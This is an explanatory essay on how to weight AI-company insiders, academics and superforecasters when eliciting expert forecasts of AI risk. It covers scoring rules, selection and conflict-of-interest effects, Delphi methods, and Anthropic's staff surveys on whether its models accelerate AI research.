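# Weighting insiders and outsiders when eliciting expert forecasts of AI risk

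## Whose forecasts are combined, and what a weight does

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject to estimate probabilities when the data that would settle the question do not exist. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists have used it for decades. Researchers now use it to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, an event with no past cases to count. The question they want answered, such as whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, is the target question. They usually put it to three groups: staff of AI companies, academics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with proven records of accuracy on other subjects. The groups give different answers, which someone then has to combine into one figure for a government or foundation.

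METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that experts and superforecasters disagreed about the chance of a three-fold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, measured by the growth of effective computing power. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. An analyst who weights the two medians equally gets 14%. One who gives the experts three times as much weight gets 17%, and one who gives the superforecasters three times as much gets 11%. The three analysts have the same information about AI, so their results differ only because of the weights.

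*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, defines a weight as a non-negative number that expresses how much the person combining the forecasts trusts a given forecaster. The weights add up to one, and in a plain average they are all equal. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of elicitation techniques, objects that equal weighting treats all experts as equally knowledgeable, which they seldom are. Letting experts weight themselves also has problems. The review cites evidence that women ranked their own expertise lower than men did, and it warns that overconfidence could do particular damage under such a scheme.

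Equal weighting can mean giving the same weight to each person or to each group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecasters carry about 15% of the total weight if each person counts equally, and half if each group does.

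The choice of panelists can determine how much weight insiders and outsiders get before anyone has thought about weighting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered anonymously, in rounds. Its main finding is that they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Suppose ten people on a panel of that size worked for companies at the frontier of AI development. They would hold 3.7% of the weight in a plain average, so if all ten raised their answers by 27 percentage points, the average would rise by about one point.

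An average with non-negative weights always falls between the lowest and highest answers that went into it. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, raised this limit in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.3%. Karger resisted choosing weights that give a figure between the two, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. People may be bad at telling one in a million from one in a hundred, in which case the truth could lie below both figures. The samples may also misrepresent the groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger they were not taking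 part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

Giving superforecasters more weight does not always lower the combined forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, in which the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

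### What each group can be expected to know

Insiders, the people who work for companies developing frontier AI, see models before release and know what their employers plan to build next. They also see data that has no public substitute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND in April, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) single out the companies' private data on how far AI already speeds up AI research: internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes, and analyses of the research pipeline. But they also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

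This early access to models may also cover less of the target question than it seems to. A catastrophe depends on what models can do and on what governments, armies and criminals then do. Karger found that the XPT's experts and superforecasters agreed fairly well about the progress of AI itself. They disagreed about whether regulation would intervene and whether the progress would lead to harm, and seeing next year's model early doesn't help much with those questions.

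Academics know the science, and their salaries do not depend on a product. Those who study a particular hazard, such as pathogens or computer intrusion, know things that few people at an AI company know. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that these domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce. They also thought that a meaningful estimate requires both deep knowledge of a hazard and enough understanding of AI development, and that people with both are even scarcer. For example, a virologist may know exactly which step in making a pathogen amateurs fail at, but not know whether a current model can guide an amateur through it.

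Superforecasters know how to put numbers on uncertainty. Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and a company, Good Judgment Inc, has since certified others. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, told the Forecasting Research Institute how he forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He first read the question's fine print and considered whether the official definition of "driverless" might change before the deadline. He then took the base rate, 0.27% at the end of 2024, and extended a trend of doubling every year, which gave his forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027. Mayland guessed that he was giving more thought than the experts to regulators and to the physical work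 of expanding city by city.

On another question, whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, the biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a public remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Much of Mayland's work was judging how seriously to take Hassabis. A superforecaster's number can therefore partly reflect an insider's opinion, and averaging the groups as though they were independent then counts that opinion twice.

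The categories also overlap in other ways, and a single box marked "academic" or "industry" hides most of them. Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, so a frontier company pays him to study how its technology could go wrong. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, in support of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned. Leaving made Coxon an outsider by any definition based on employer, but it didn't change what Coxon knew. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board that same week. A director is not an employee but does see company plans. Yann LeCun has been a university professor and Meta's chief AI scientist, and now has a company of his own. Some academics never leave the university but run their laboratories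 on company grants or donated computing time.

### Probability forecasts, calibration and the Brier score

A probability forecast is one number for an event that either happens or doesn't. Forecasters must all mean the same event, but in public debate they usually don't. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different event, so no choice of weights would give a sensible average of the two figures.

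For a date or a quantity, organisers instead ask for a quantile forecast, which gives values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. In the LEAP survey of mid-2026, experts forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, so those years are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects Americans to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031, with a 25% chance of $93 billion or more.

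Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events to which they give an 80% probability should occur. If they give quantiles, about half of the true values should fall between their 25th and 75th percentiles. Calibration can only be judged over many resolved questions, not from a single forecast. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. If half of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Suppose another forecaster says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve "yes", and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and also separates likely events from unlikely ones.

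The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better. Suppose two people forecast the same event at 80% and 60%, and it happens. The bolder forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the more cautious one scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.36. In the 100-question example, the forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 and the one who sorts the questions scores 0.09.

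Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *r* can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 60% but reports 80% has an expected score of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for reporting 60%.

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero. The score on one ordinary question far outweighs that difference, even though the two forecasts would justify very different prevention budgets.

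### Knowledge, calibration and motive

Arguments about whom to trust on AI risk tend to confuse who knows the most, who is best calibrated and who has a reason to give a biased answer. Someone who knows a lot about AI can still be poorly calibrated or have a reason to give a biased answer.

People often know a subject well without judging it accurately. Sarma and colleagues recount a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers worked on open-source software with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed that the tools had sped them up by 20%. The programmers were doing the work themselves and had no obvious motive to mislead. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a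 wild guess".

Forecasters shade when they report a number other than the one they believe. Even a well-calibrated insider can report a number that suits an employer, and one can't tell in advance whether it will be too high or too low, because low estimates of risk reassure regulators and customers while high ones advertise a powerful product. When Hubinger gave his figure, weeks before Anthropic's stock-market listing, some of the public called it a communications blunder and others called it calculated fear marketing, according to Axios. Sarma and colleagues see an incentive for researchers at the leading companies to talk up how much AI already contributes to their work. Outsiders have motives too, since a safety researcher at a university, for example, competes for grants that exist because people are worried.

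Each fault also has its own remedy. An organiser can brief a forecaster who lacks facts, correct for one who is consistently overconfident, and offer anonymity to one whose employer is watching. Cutting the forecaster's weight is less precise than any of these remedies, and with an insider it also discards information that nobody else on the panel has.

Sarma and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), and that "there is no empirical basis for weighting them". Their reasons are that nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long and vague ones. They also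 cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts'.

"No empirical basis" is a strong claim, and the only work cited for it is Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, a 2015 book that predates the XPT and LEAP. The review is not presented as systematic, and language models drafted most of its prose, which its human authors then checked and revised. The claim may still be right, and the participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were similarly unsure. They granted that some superforecasters compete with specialists on certain estimates, but doubted that this would extend to technical and novel questions about AI. But data could refute the claim, and some of the data exist. The XPT alone put 45 shorter-run questions to both groups, and LEAP has been adding more since 2025, so one can check which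 group did better on questions of that kind, at least.

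## Choosing the panel and handling conflicts of interest

An organiser has to fill a panel before anyone can score it, and must first decide how many people to take from each group. Adding more of the same kind of person helps less than one might expect, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

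*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

forecasters whose errors are unrelated. If ρ is 0.3, ten forecasters are worth 2.7 unrelated ones, and fifty are worth 3.2. No number of them is worth more than 1/ρ, which is 3.3. An organiser with ten superforecasters would therefore usually gain more from a few virologists than from forty more superforecasters. Each group still has to be large enough to hide its members, though. If only two people on a panel work for a given company, their manager can guess which answers are theirs.

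Organisers find panelists through publication lists, staff pages, colleagues' recommendations and their own contacts. Citation counts favour senior academics and miss company researchers who aren't free to publish. People asked for recommendations tend to name their friends, who often share their views.

Most people invited to join an expert panel decline. For a recent survey on AI's economic effects, the organisers wanted 50 participants from the AI industry. They drew names from the companies with the largest or best-rated models and from the best-funded start-ups, and sent about 2,200 invitations, perhaps inviting some people more than once. Only 27 took part, and some of them may only build products on other companies' models. Nearly 600 invitations to AI policy researchers at think tanks produced another 24 participants. The organisers already knew superforecasters from earlier projects,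 and 38 of them took part.

An acceptance rate near 1% can bias the results, because people often decline for reasons related to what the study is measuring. METR (2026) had this problem when it tried to repeat its trial of programmers working with and without AI tools. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the ones who gained most from the tools, so METR concluded that its new estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes changed who took part.

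On AI risk, refusals may bias the panel's average in both directions, as Karger's busy experts and dismissive superforecasters suggest. An organiser can estimate the net effect by asking a random sample of the people who declined for a single number. Suppose 40 of 200 invited people answer, with an average of 10%, and the follow-up suggests that the other 160 would have averaged 2%. The estimated average for all 200 is then 3.6%.

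### Who enters the field

Even if every invited expert responded, the panel could be skewed, because people choose their careers partly by what they believe. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists have all read the same evidence. A hundred of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, so their average is 2.9%. If 45% of the more worried group but only 5% of the others take up AI safety research, the new field has 90 members, half from each group, and their average is 10.5%. A survey of these "AI safety experts" would give a figure more than three times the average of the original 1,000, even though nobody knows more than anyone else and everyone reports their beliefs accurately.

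The same pattern could also arise because people who study a danger learn things that make them fear it, in which case the specialists' higher figure is the one to trust. An organiser can ask panelists what they would have answered before they entered the field, but people remember their old opinions badly. A better test is to pay capable outsiders to study the field for some weeks and see whether their forecasts move towards the specialists'.

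Company staff have probably been selected in a different way. Someone who expects AI to remain a modest office tool has little reason to join a frontier developer, and someone who is sure that it will kill everyone has a reason to stay away or resign. Insiders will therefore probably give high forecasts of capability, and the most extreme forecasts of harm will probably be under-represented among them, although some people join because they are worried. Superforecasters were also selected, since they earned the title on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so. Things usually stay the same over such short periods, so a person inclined to expect sudden upheaval would have had trouble reaching the top 2%.

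### Interests, and which way they push

A conflict of interest differs from selection because it can change what people report even if their beliefs stay the same. The directions of bias listed below are predicted from incentives alone, and the size of these biases on AI panels is unknown.

| Group and interest | Forecasts of what AI will be able to do | Forecasts of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders: company shares, a reputation for building the best models | Higher | Lower |
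| Academics: grants, the prestige of their own methods | Higher if their methods drive the progress, lower if a rival's do | Higher if the grants pay for work on risk |
| Safety researchers: commitment to a cause | Higher | Higher |
| Superforecasters: their track record, the approval of funders | Lower, since sudden change is rarely the safe bet | Lower for the record, higher for a funder who worries about AI |

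An insider who owns shares in an AI company gains when investors expect powerful models and loses when legislators expect dangerous ones. This insider has a reason to give a high probability that AI will do most office work by 2030 and a low probability that it will cause a $100 billion disaster. If an organiser suspects insiders of "hype" and lowers all their probabilities, this will correct the first forecast but make the second one worse. Insiders also have a reason to forecast low on some capability questions. If a company has promised costly precautions once its models can do a certain task, its staff have a reason to conclude that the models can't do it yet.

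People can hold several interests at once. A safety researcher at a frontier company may own shares that would lose value in a regulatory crackdown and also have publicly called for one. An employee who resigned in protest no longer has to please that employer, but their reputation depends on the resignation having been right.

Forecasters who care about their track record have an incentive to give low probabilities of extinction. They can be criticized for their forecasts only if humanity survives, and in that case the high figures will look wrong.

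### Managers, analysts and engineers

Company earnings are useful for comparing insiders with outsiders, because managers and stock-market analysts forecast the same number and the actual figure is published within a year. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared their forecasts of annual earnings per share. Analysts were more accurate at companies whose performance follows the wider economy, through factors such as GDP and energy costs, while managers were more accurate where earnings depended on decisions that were hard for outsiders to foresee, for instance when a company had unusually large inventories or spare capacity.

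If this carries over to AI, insiders should be better than outsiders at predicting whether their company will release a model next year that passes a given test. They should have no such advantage in predicting what governments, rivals and criminals will do, which corresponds to the wider economy in earnings forecasts. The comparison is loose, since companies have past earnings to learn from but no past AI catastrophes. It still suggests splitting a target question into parts and relying on insiders for the parts about their own companies.

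Managers also have a reason to forecast low. Investors reward a company for beating expectations, so a manager who expects to sell shares would like analysts' forecasts to be slightly too low. In 2004 Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found that analysts tended to be too optimistic at the start of the year and too pessimistic just before the results came out. The pattern was strongest at companies that were about to issue shares or whose managers were about to sell their own, which is consistent with managers talking forecasts down at the end of the year.

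Stock analysts have a conflict of interest when their bank also sells the company's shares. In 1998, Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols compared these analysts with others who had no tie to the company. The tied analysts gave more favourable recommendations and higher forecasts of long-run growth, but their forecasts of the next earnings were not generally higher. A year later, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that, among companies new to the stock market, shares recommended by the selling banks' own analysts later performed worse than shares recommended by independent analysts.

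The result on near-term earnings suggests that testing people on short-run questions may not reveal bias. An analyst who is wrong about next quarter loses credibility within weeks, but one who is too optimistic about the next five years can keep it for a long time. An insider might likewise forecast next year's benchmark scores honestly, build an excellent record, and still slant their forecast for 2100.

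Energy researchers have compared long-run forecasts from experts with different types of employer. In 2013 Laura Díaz Anadón, Gregory Nemet and Elena Verdolini pooled three American and European elicitations on the cost of nuclear power in 2030. After allowing for differences in the technologies and survey designs, they found that industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did. Industry experts may have been more pessimistic, even though their industry sells reactors, because they had seen construction projects overrun or because a high estimate supports a request for subsidy.

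The gap did not appear for every technology. The same researchers and a colleague did a similar analysis for solar panels, using 65 experts from five studies, and found that the type of employer made no difference to the central estimates. When they later combined 16 elicitations on five energy technologies, with 169 experts in total, the effect of affiliation varied by technology, but private-sector experts generally gave narrower ranges than academics and officials. All these forecasts are about 2030, so nobody can yet say whether the industry experts were better informed or just more confident.

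Together, the studies give little support for applying a standard discount to industry experts' forecasts. They found those forecasts too high, too low or no different from outsiders', depending on the question and when its answer would be known. The studies do support recording each panelist's employer and asking for ranges as well as central estimates.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

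AI companies already elicit forecasts from insiders when they ask employees whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The threshold reflects a concern that AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The model had reached the top of most automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

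METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey on several grounds. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 staff had thought the chance was 40%, which is a very large risk, they would all have chosen that answer. Staff could also see from the form's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide about the threshold. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

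Five of the 16 participants initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It did not question the other 11, who had given the convenient answer. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

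Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It expected Anthropic to correct the report on the missing answer. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of the model automating a field of research in the months it had been public. For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

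A high answer to this question would have been inconvenient for the company. Anthropic has also asked its staff how much its models speed up their work, a question on which a high answer is flattering. A post by wunan quotes the November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the median heavy user reported a two-fold speedup and the mean was over three-fold. Another staff survey appeared in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model), with a geometric mean of about four-fold.

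Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reproduces a passage in which METR wrote that it suspected the four-fold figure was too high. Anthropic itself had estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Both figures can be right, because a researcher who writes code four times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But people are also bad at judging their own speed, as the programmers in METR's earlier trial showed.

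METR (2026) later asked a wider group of technical workers similar questions about how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that, compared with working without AI, it had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR thinks they may have remembered its findings about how people overestimate such effects. If so, telling panelists about past errors before they answer could be an easy way to reduce overestimation, although a lower answer is not necessarily more accurate.

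So the same company's staff had reasons to give low answers in one survey and high answers in another. Nobody has shown that they did so deliberately. Honest misjudgement would explain the high answers just as well, and an organiser who sees only the numbers can't tell whether they were deliberately skewed.

The Mythos 5.1 card, published in September, contains no new staff survey in its assessment of automated research. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. To judge the acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition, and named its staff's daily experience with the model as the most significant reason. This is still insider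 judgement, but outsiders have no published question or count of answers to criticise.

Anthropic also uses a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the previous Claude Opus 5. The company keeps most of its direct evidence about the pace of research secret.

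*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small outside team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

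The team also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out the estimate and its range, which would have let readers judge how close the figure was to two.

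In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited METR's new estimate of the acceleration, published only days before, and accused the company of gaslighting its readers.

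METR's central figures don't quite prove Mowshowitz right. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But the estimates run as high as 2.9, so the claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace is little better than a guess, and it comes from the company with the most to lose from concluding that it has.

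### Excluding, disclosing, separating and calling witnesses

The simplest response to such conflicts is to leave insiders off the panel. This removes their interests, but it also deprives the panel of data that METR needed special access to see. The remaining members would have to forecast the pace of AI research from public sources, which in August showed only that AI had not yet doubled that pace.

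Disclosure keeps insiders on the panel and tells readers what those insiders have at stake, but readers don't know how much to discount their forecasts. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close sent them suggestions, and some of these advisers earned more if the guess was high. Those advisers inflated their suggestions even more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice too little and guessed less accurately than without the disclosure.

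The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which decides whether substances cause cancer, lets some experts with conflicts of interest provide information but not judge it. IARC asks prospective participants about their employment, consulting, research funding and investments, and formally invites them only after assessing their answers. Participants update their answers when the meeting opens, and IARC publishes significant conflicts. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2006), a person with essential knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussions, but they may not chair a meeting, draft text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation.

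Observers, who may come from companies, have a smaller role. They follow the meeting but, according to IARC, speak only when the chair invites them to, usually after the scientists have discussed the data.

The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical companies, complains that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, apparently because it assumes their employers make them biased. The council has an obvious interest here, but it is right that an employer is a poor guide to bias. On IARC's form, an AI company's employee would have to declare their job and shares, but a professor would not have to declare that they had spent ten years telling newspapers that AI will kill everyone, or that it can't.

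Earthquake researchers separate the role of arguing for a theory from the role of judging it. In the late 1980s, two large studies of the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States produced very different results, and the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) was formed to work out why. In 1997 it recommended giving experts distinct roles. A proponent expert argues for a particular theory and may be partisan. A resource expert knows a data set or method and presents it impartially. An evaluator expert listens to both, challenges them, judges how much credence each theory deserves, and supplies the probabilities. Experts may change roles during a study but have to say so, and evaluators have to set aside any theory of their own.

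On an AI panel, an employee who measures how much AI speeds up a company's research would be a resource expert. Hubinger, who has publicly given a figure for extinction, would be a proponent, and so would a well-known sceptic. Evaluators are harder to find because they need to understand the technical evidence without having a public position to defend. A panel of them would still be subject to the selection effects that determine who enters a field, and choosing them gives the organiser a lot of influence.

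If insiders may testify as witnesses but not forecast, the panel also loses whatever they know but aren't allowed to disclose. This matters more for AI than for chemicals or earthquakes, because an AI company's most useful evidence is often confidential, whereas IARC reviews evidence that it can discuss openly. An employee can't tell the panel that an unreleased model has just done something alarming, but can factor it into a forecast without revealing it. METR did much the same in the Mythos 5.1 card, saying that a source it could not disclose had made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

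The best arrangement is probably to have insiders both brief the panel and forecast. They would first declare their interests, brief the whole panel and answer questions. They would then forecast anonymously like everyone else, and the organiser would publish their results as a separate group, next to the panel's combined figure with and without them. If the two combined figures are close, the conflict of interest doesn't matter for that question, and if they are far apart, readers can see how much depends on trusting the insiders. The method needs more than a handful of insiders, from more than one company, and it doesn't settle which figure a government should use.

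Outsiders with access to a company's private information could reduce the need to choose between informed forecasters and independent ones. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could serve as experts who have seen the private data but own no shares in the company.

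Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company for access, and METR's work with Anthropic shows what terms can come with it. For its review of the February risk report, METR accepted a general right for Anthropic to veto publication, which Anthropic did not use. By the autumn, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. An organiser who wants embedded evaluators on a panel should ask whether their agreement with the company lets them give a probability the company dislikes.

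## Collecting the forecasts through Delphi rounds, discussion and careful wording

Emailing panelists a form and averaging their replies is easy, but it gives an insider who knows something relevant the same weight as an outsider who has misread the question, and neither sees the other's reasoning. A meeting would let them compare their reasoning, but people at meetings defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. The Delphi method is meant to share information while avoiding this deference. Panelists forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons with the names removed, and then forecast again.

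Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described the first Delphi experiment in 1963, about ten years after they ran it. They asked seven experts, four of them economists, to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, without discussing the problem with each other. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts the experts had asked for and factors their colleagues had considered. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end, but nobody could check whether the later figures were more accurate.

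Organisers today usually start by sending panelists a briefing and the questions. Each panelist forecasts alone and writes down reasons. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of answers, with the main arguments for high and low figures. Panelists then keep or revise their forecasts, and after two or three rounds the organisers average the final ones. A typical three-round study takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

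### Status and private knowledge

When forecasts are anonymous, panelists can't tell a Nobel laureate's from a graduate student's, so they have only the argument to judge by. They can also change their minds without the others knowing who did. Anonymity usually covers people's answers but not the fact that they took part. For example, many of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are co-authors of the paper, but the organisers published their comments without names.

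Anonymity works less well when a panelist has private knowledge. Suppose an insider writes, "I have seen results that make me much more worried, but I can't describe them." The other panelists can't check this or tell whether it comes from a company's head of security or from someone repeating a rumour. The organiser could confirm that the writer works for a frontier developer and label the comment accordingly. But the label would bring back the deference that the method is meant to remove, and on a panel with three insiders it would nearly identify the writer. It is safer for insiders to say what they can when they brief the panel before the first round, so that whatever they can't disclose affects only their own forecasts.

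Later rounds can cancel that effect. Suppose three panelists put a risk at 8%, 12% and 40%, an average of 20%. If each moves halfway towards the average, the answers become 14%, 16% and 30%, which are closer together but still average 20%. If only the third panelist moves, from 40% to 20%, the average falls to 13.3%. That revision removes a mistake if the panelist had misread the question, but it removes the panel's most useful information if the panelist is an insider who has seen something alarming and gives way because the other two agree. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the organiser should ask for a written explanation of every large revision and publish the first-round average next to the final one.

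### Accuracy and agreement

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who never interacted in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

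Most of these experiments tested a crude version of the method on easy material. The participants were often students answering almanac questions, and many saw only the group's median or average, without reasons. Reasons seem to matter. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received other panelists' reasons changed their forecasts less readily than people who received only numbers, but the changes they did make tended to be for the better.

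In a later comparison, published in 2011, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong asked 227 participants to estimate ten percentages. Delphi groups beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Delphi groups were also more accurate than the plain average of individual estimates. That advantage looks real but modest, at least on questions whose answers the experimenters could look up.

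Critics object that the rounds mainly produce agreement. Fred Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi is very efficient at creating consensus, but much of it comes from pressure to conform. Fergus Bolger and colleagues tested this in 2011 and found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on whether panelists changed their forecasts, even when they could read each other's reasons. The same year, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students estimated facts about Switzerland five times. Students who saw other people's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

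These findings are consistent with the favourable review, because rounds can help when errors come from missing facts and can harm when a minority is right. Insiders are likely to be a minority on an AI panel, and they can't put some of what they know into a written argument, so the objection to rounds matters more here than on a panel whose members have similar information. Rounds also don't guarantee agreement. XPT participants argued for months and barely converged.

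### Three rounds with 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three Delphi rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Participants picked the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how severe they expected the harm to be by 2030. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers, summaries of the comments and the comments themselves. In the published example, a language model had written the summary. Showing the original comments as well is a sensible precaution, because a summary can omit an argument that should have changed people's minds. Of the 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds.

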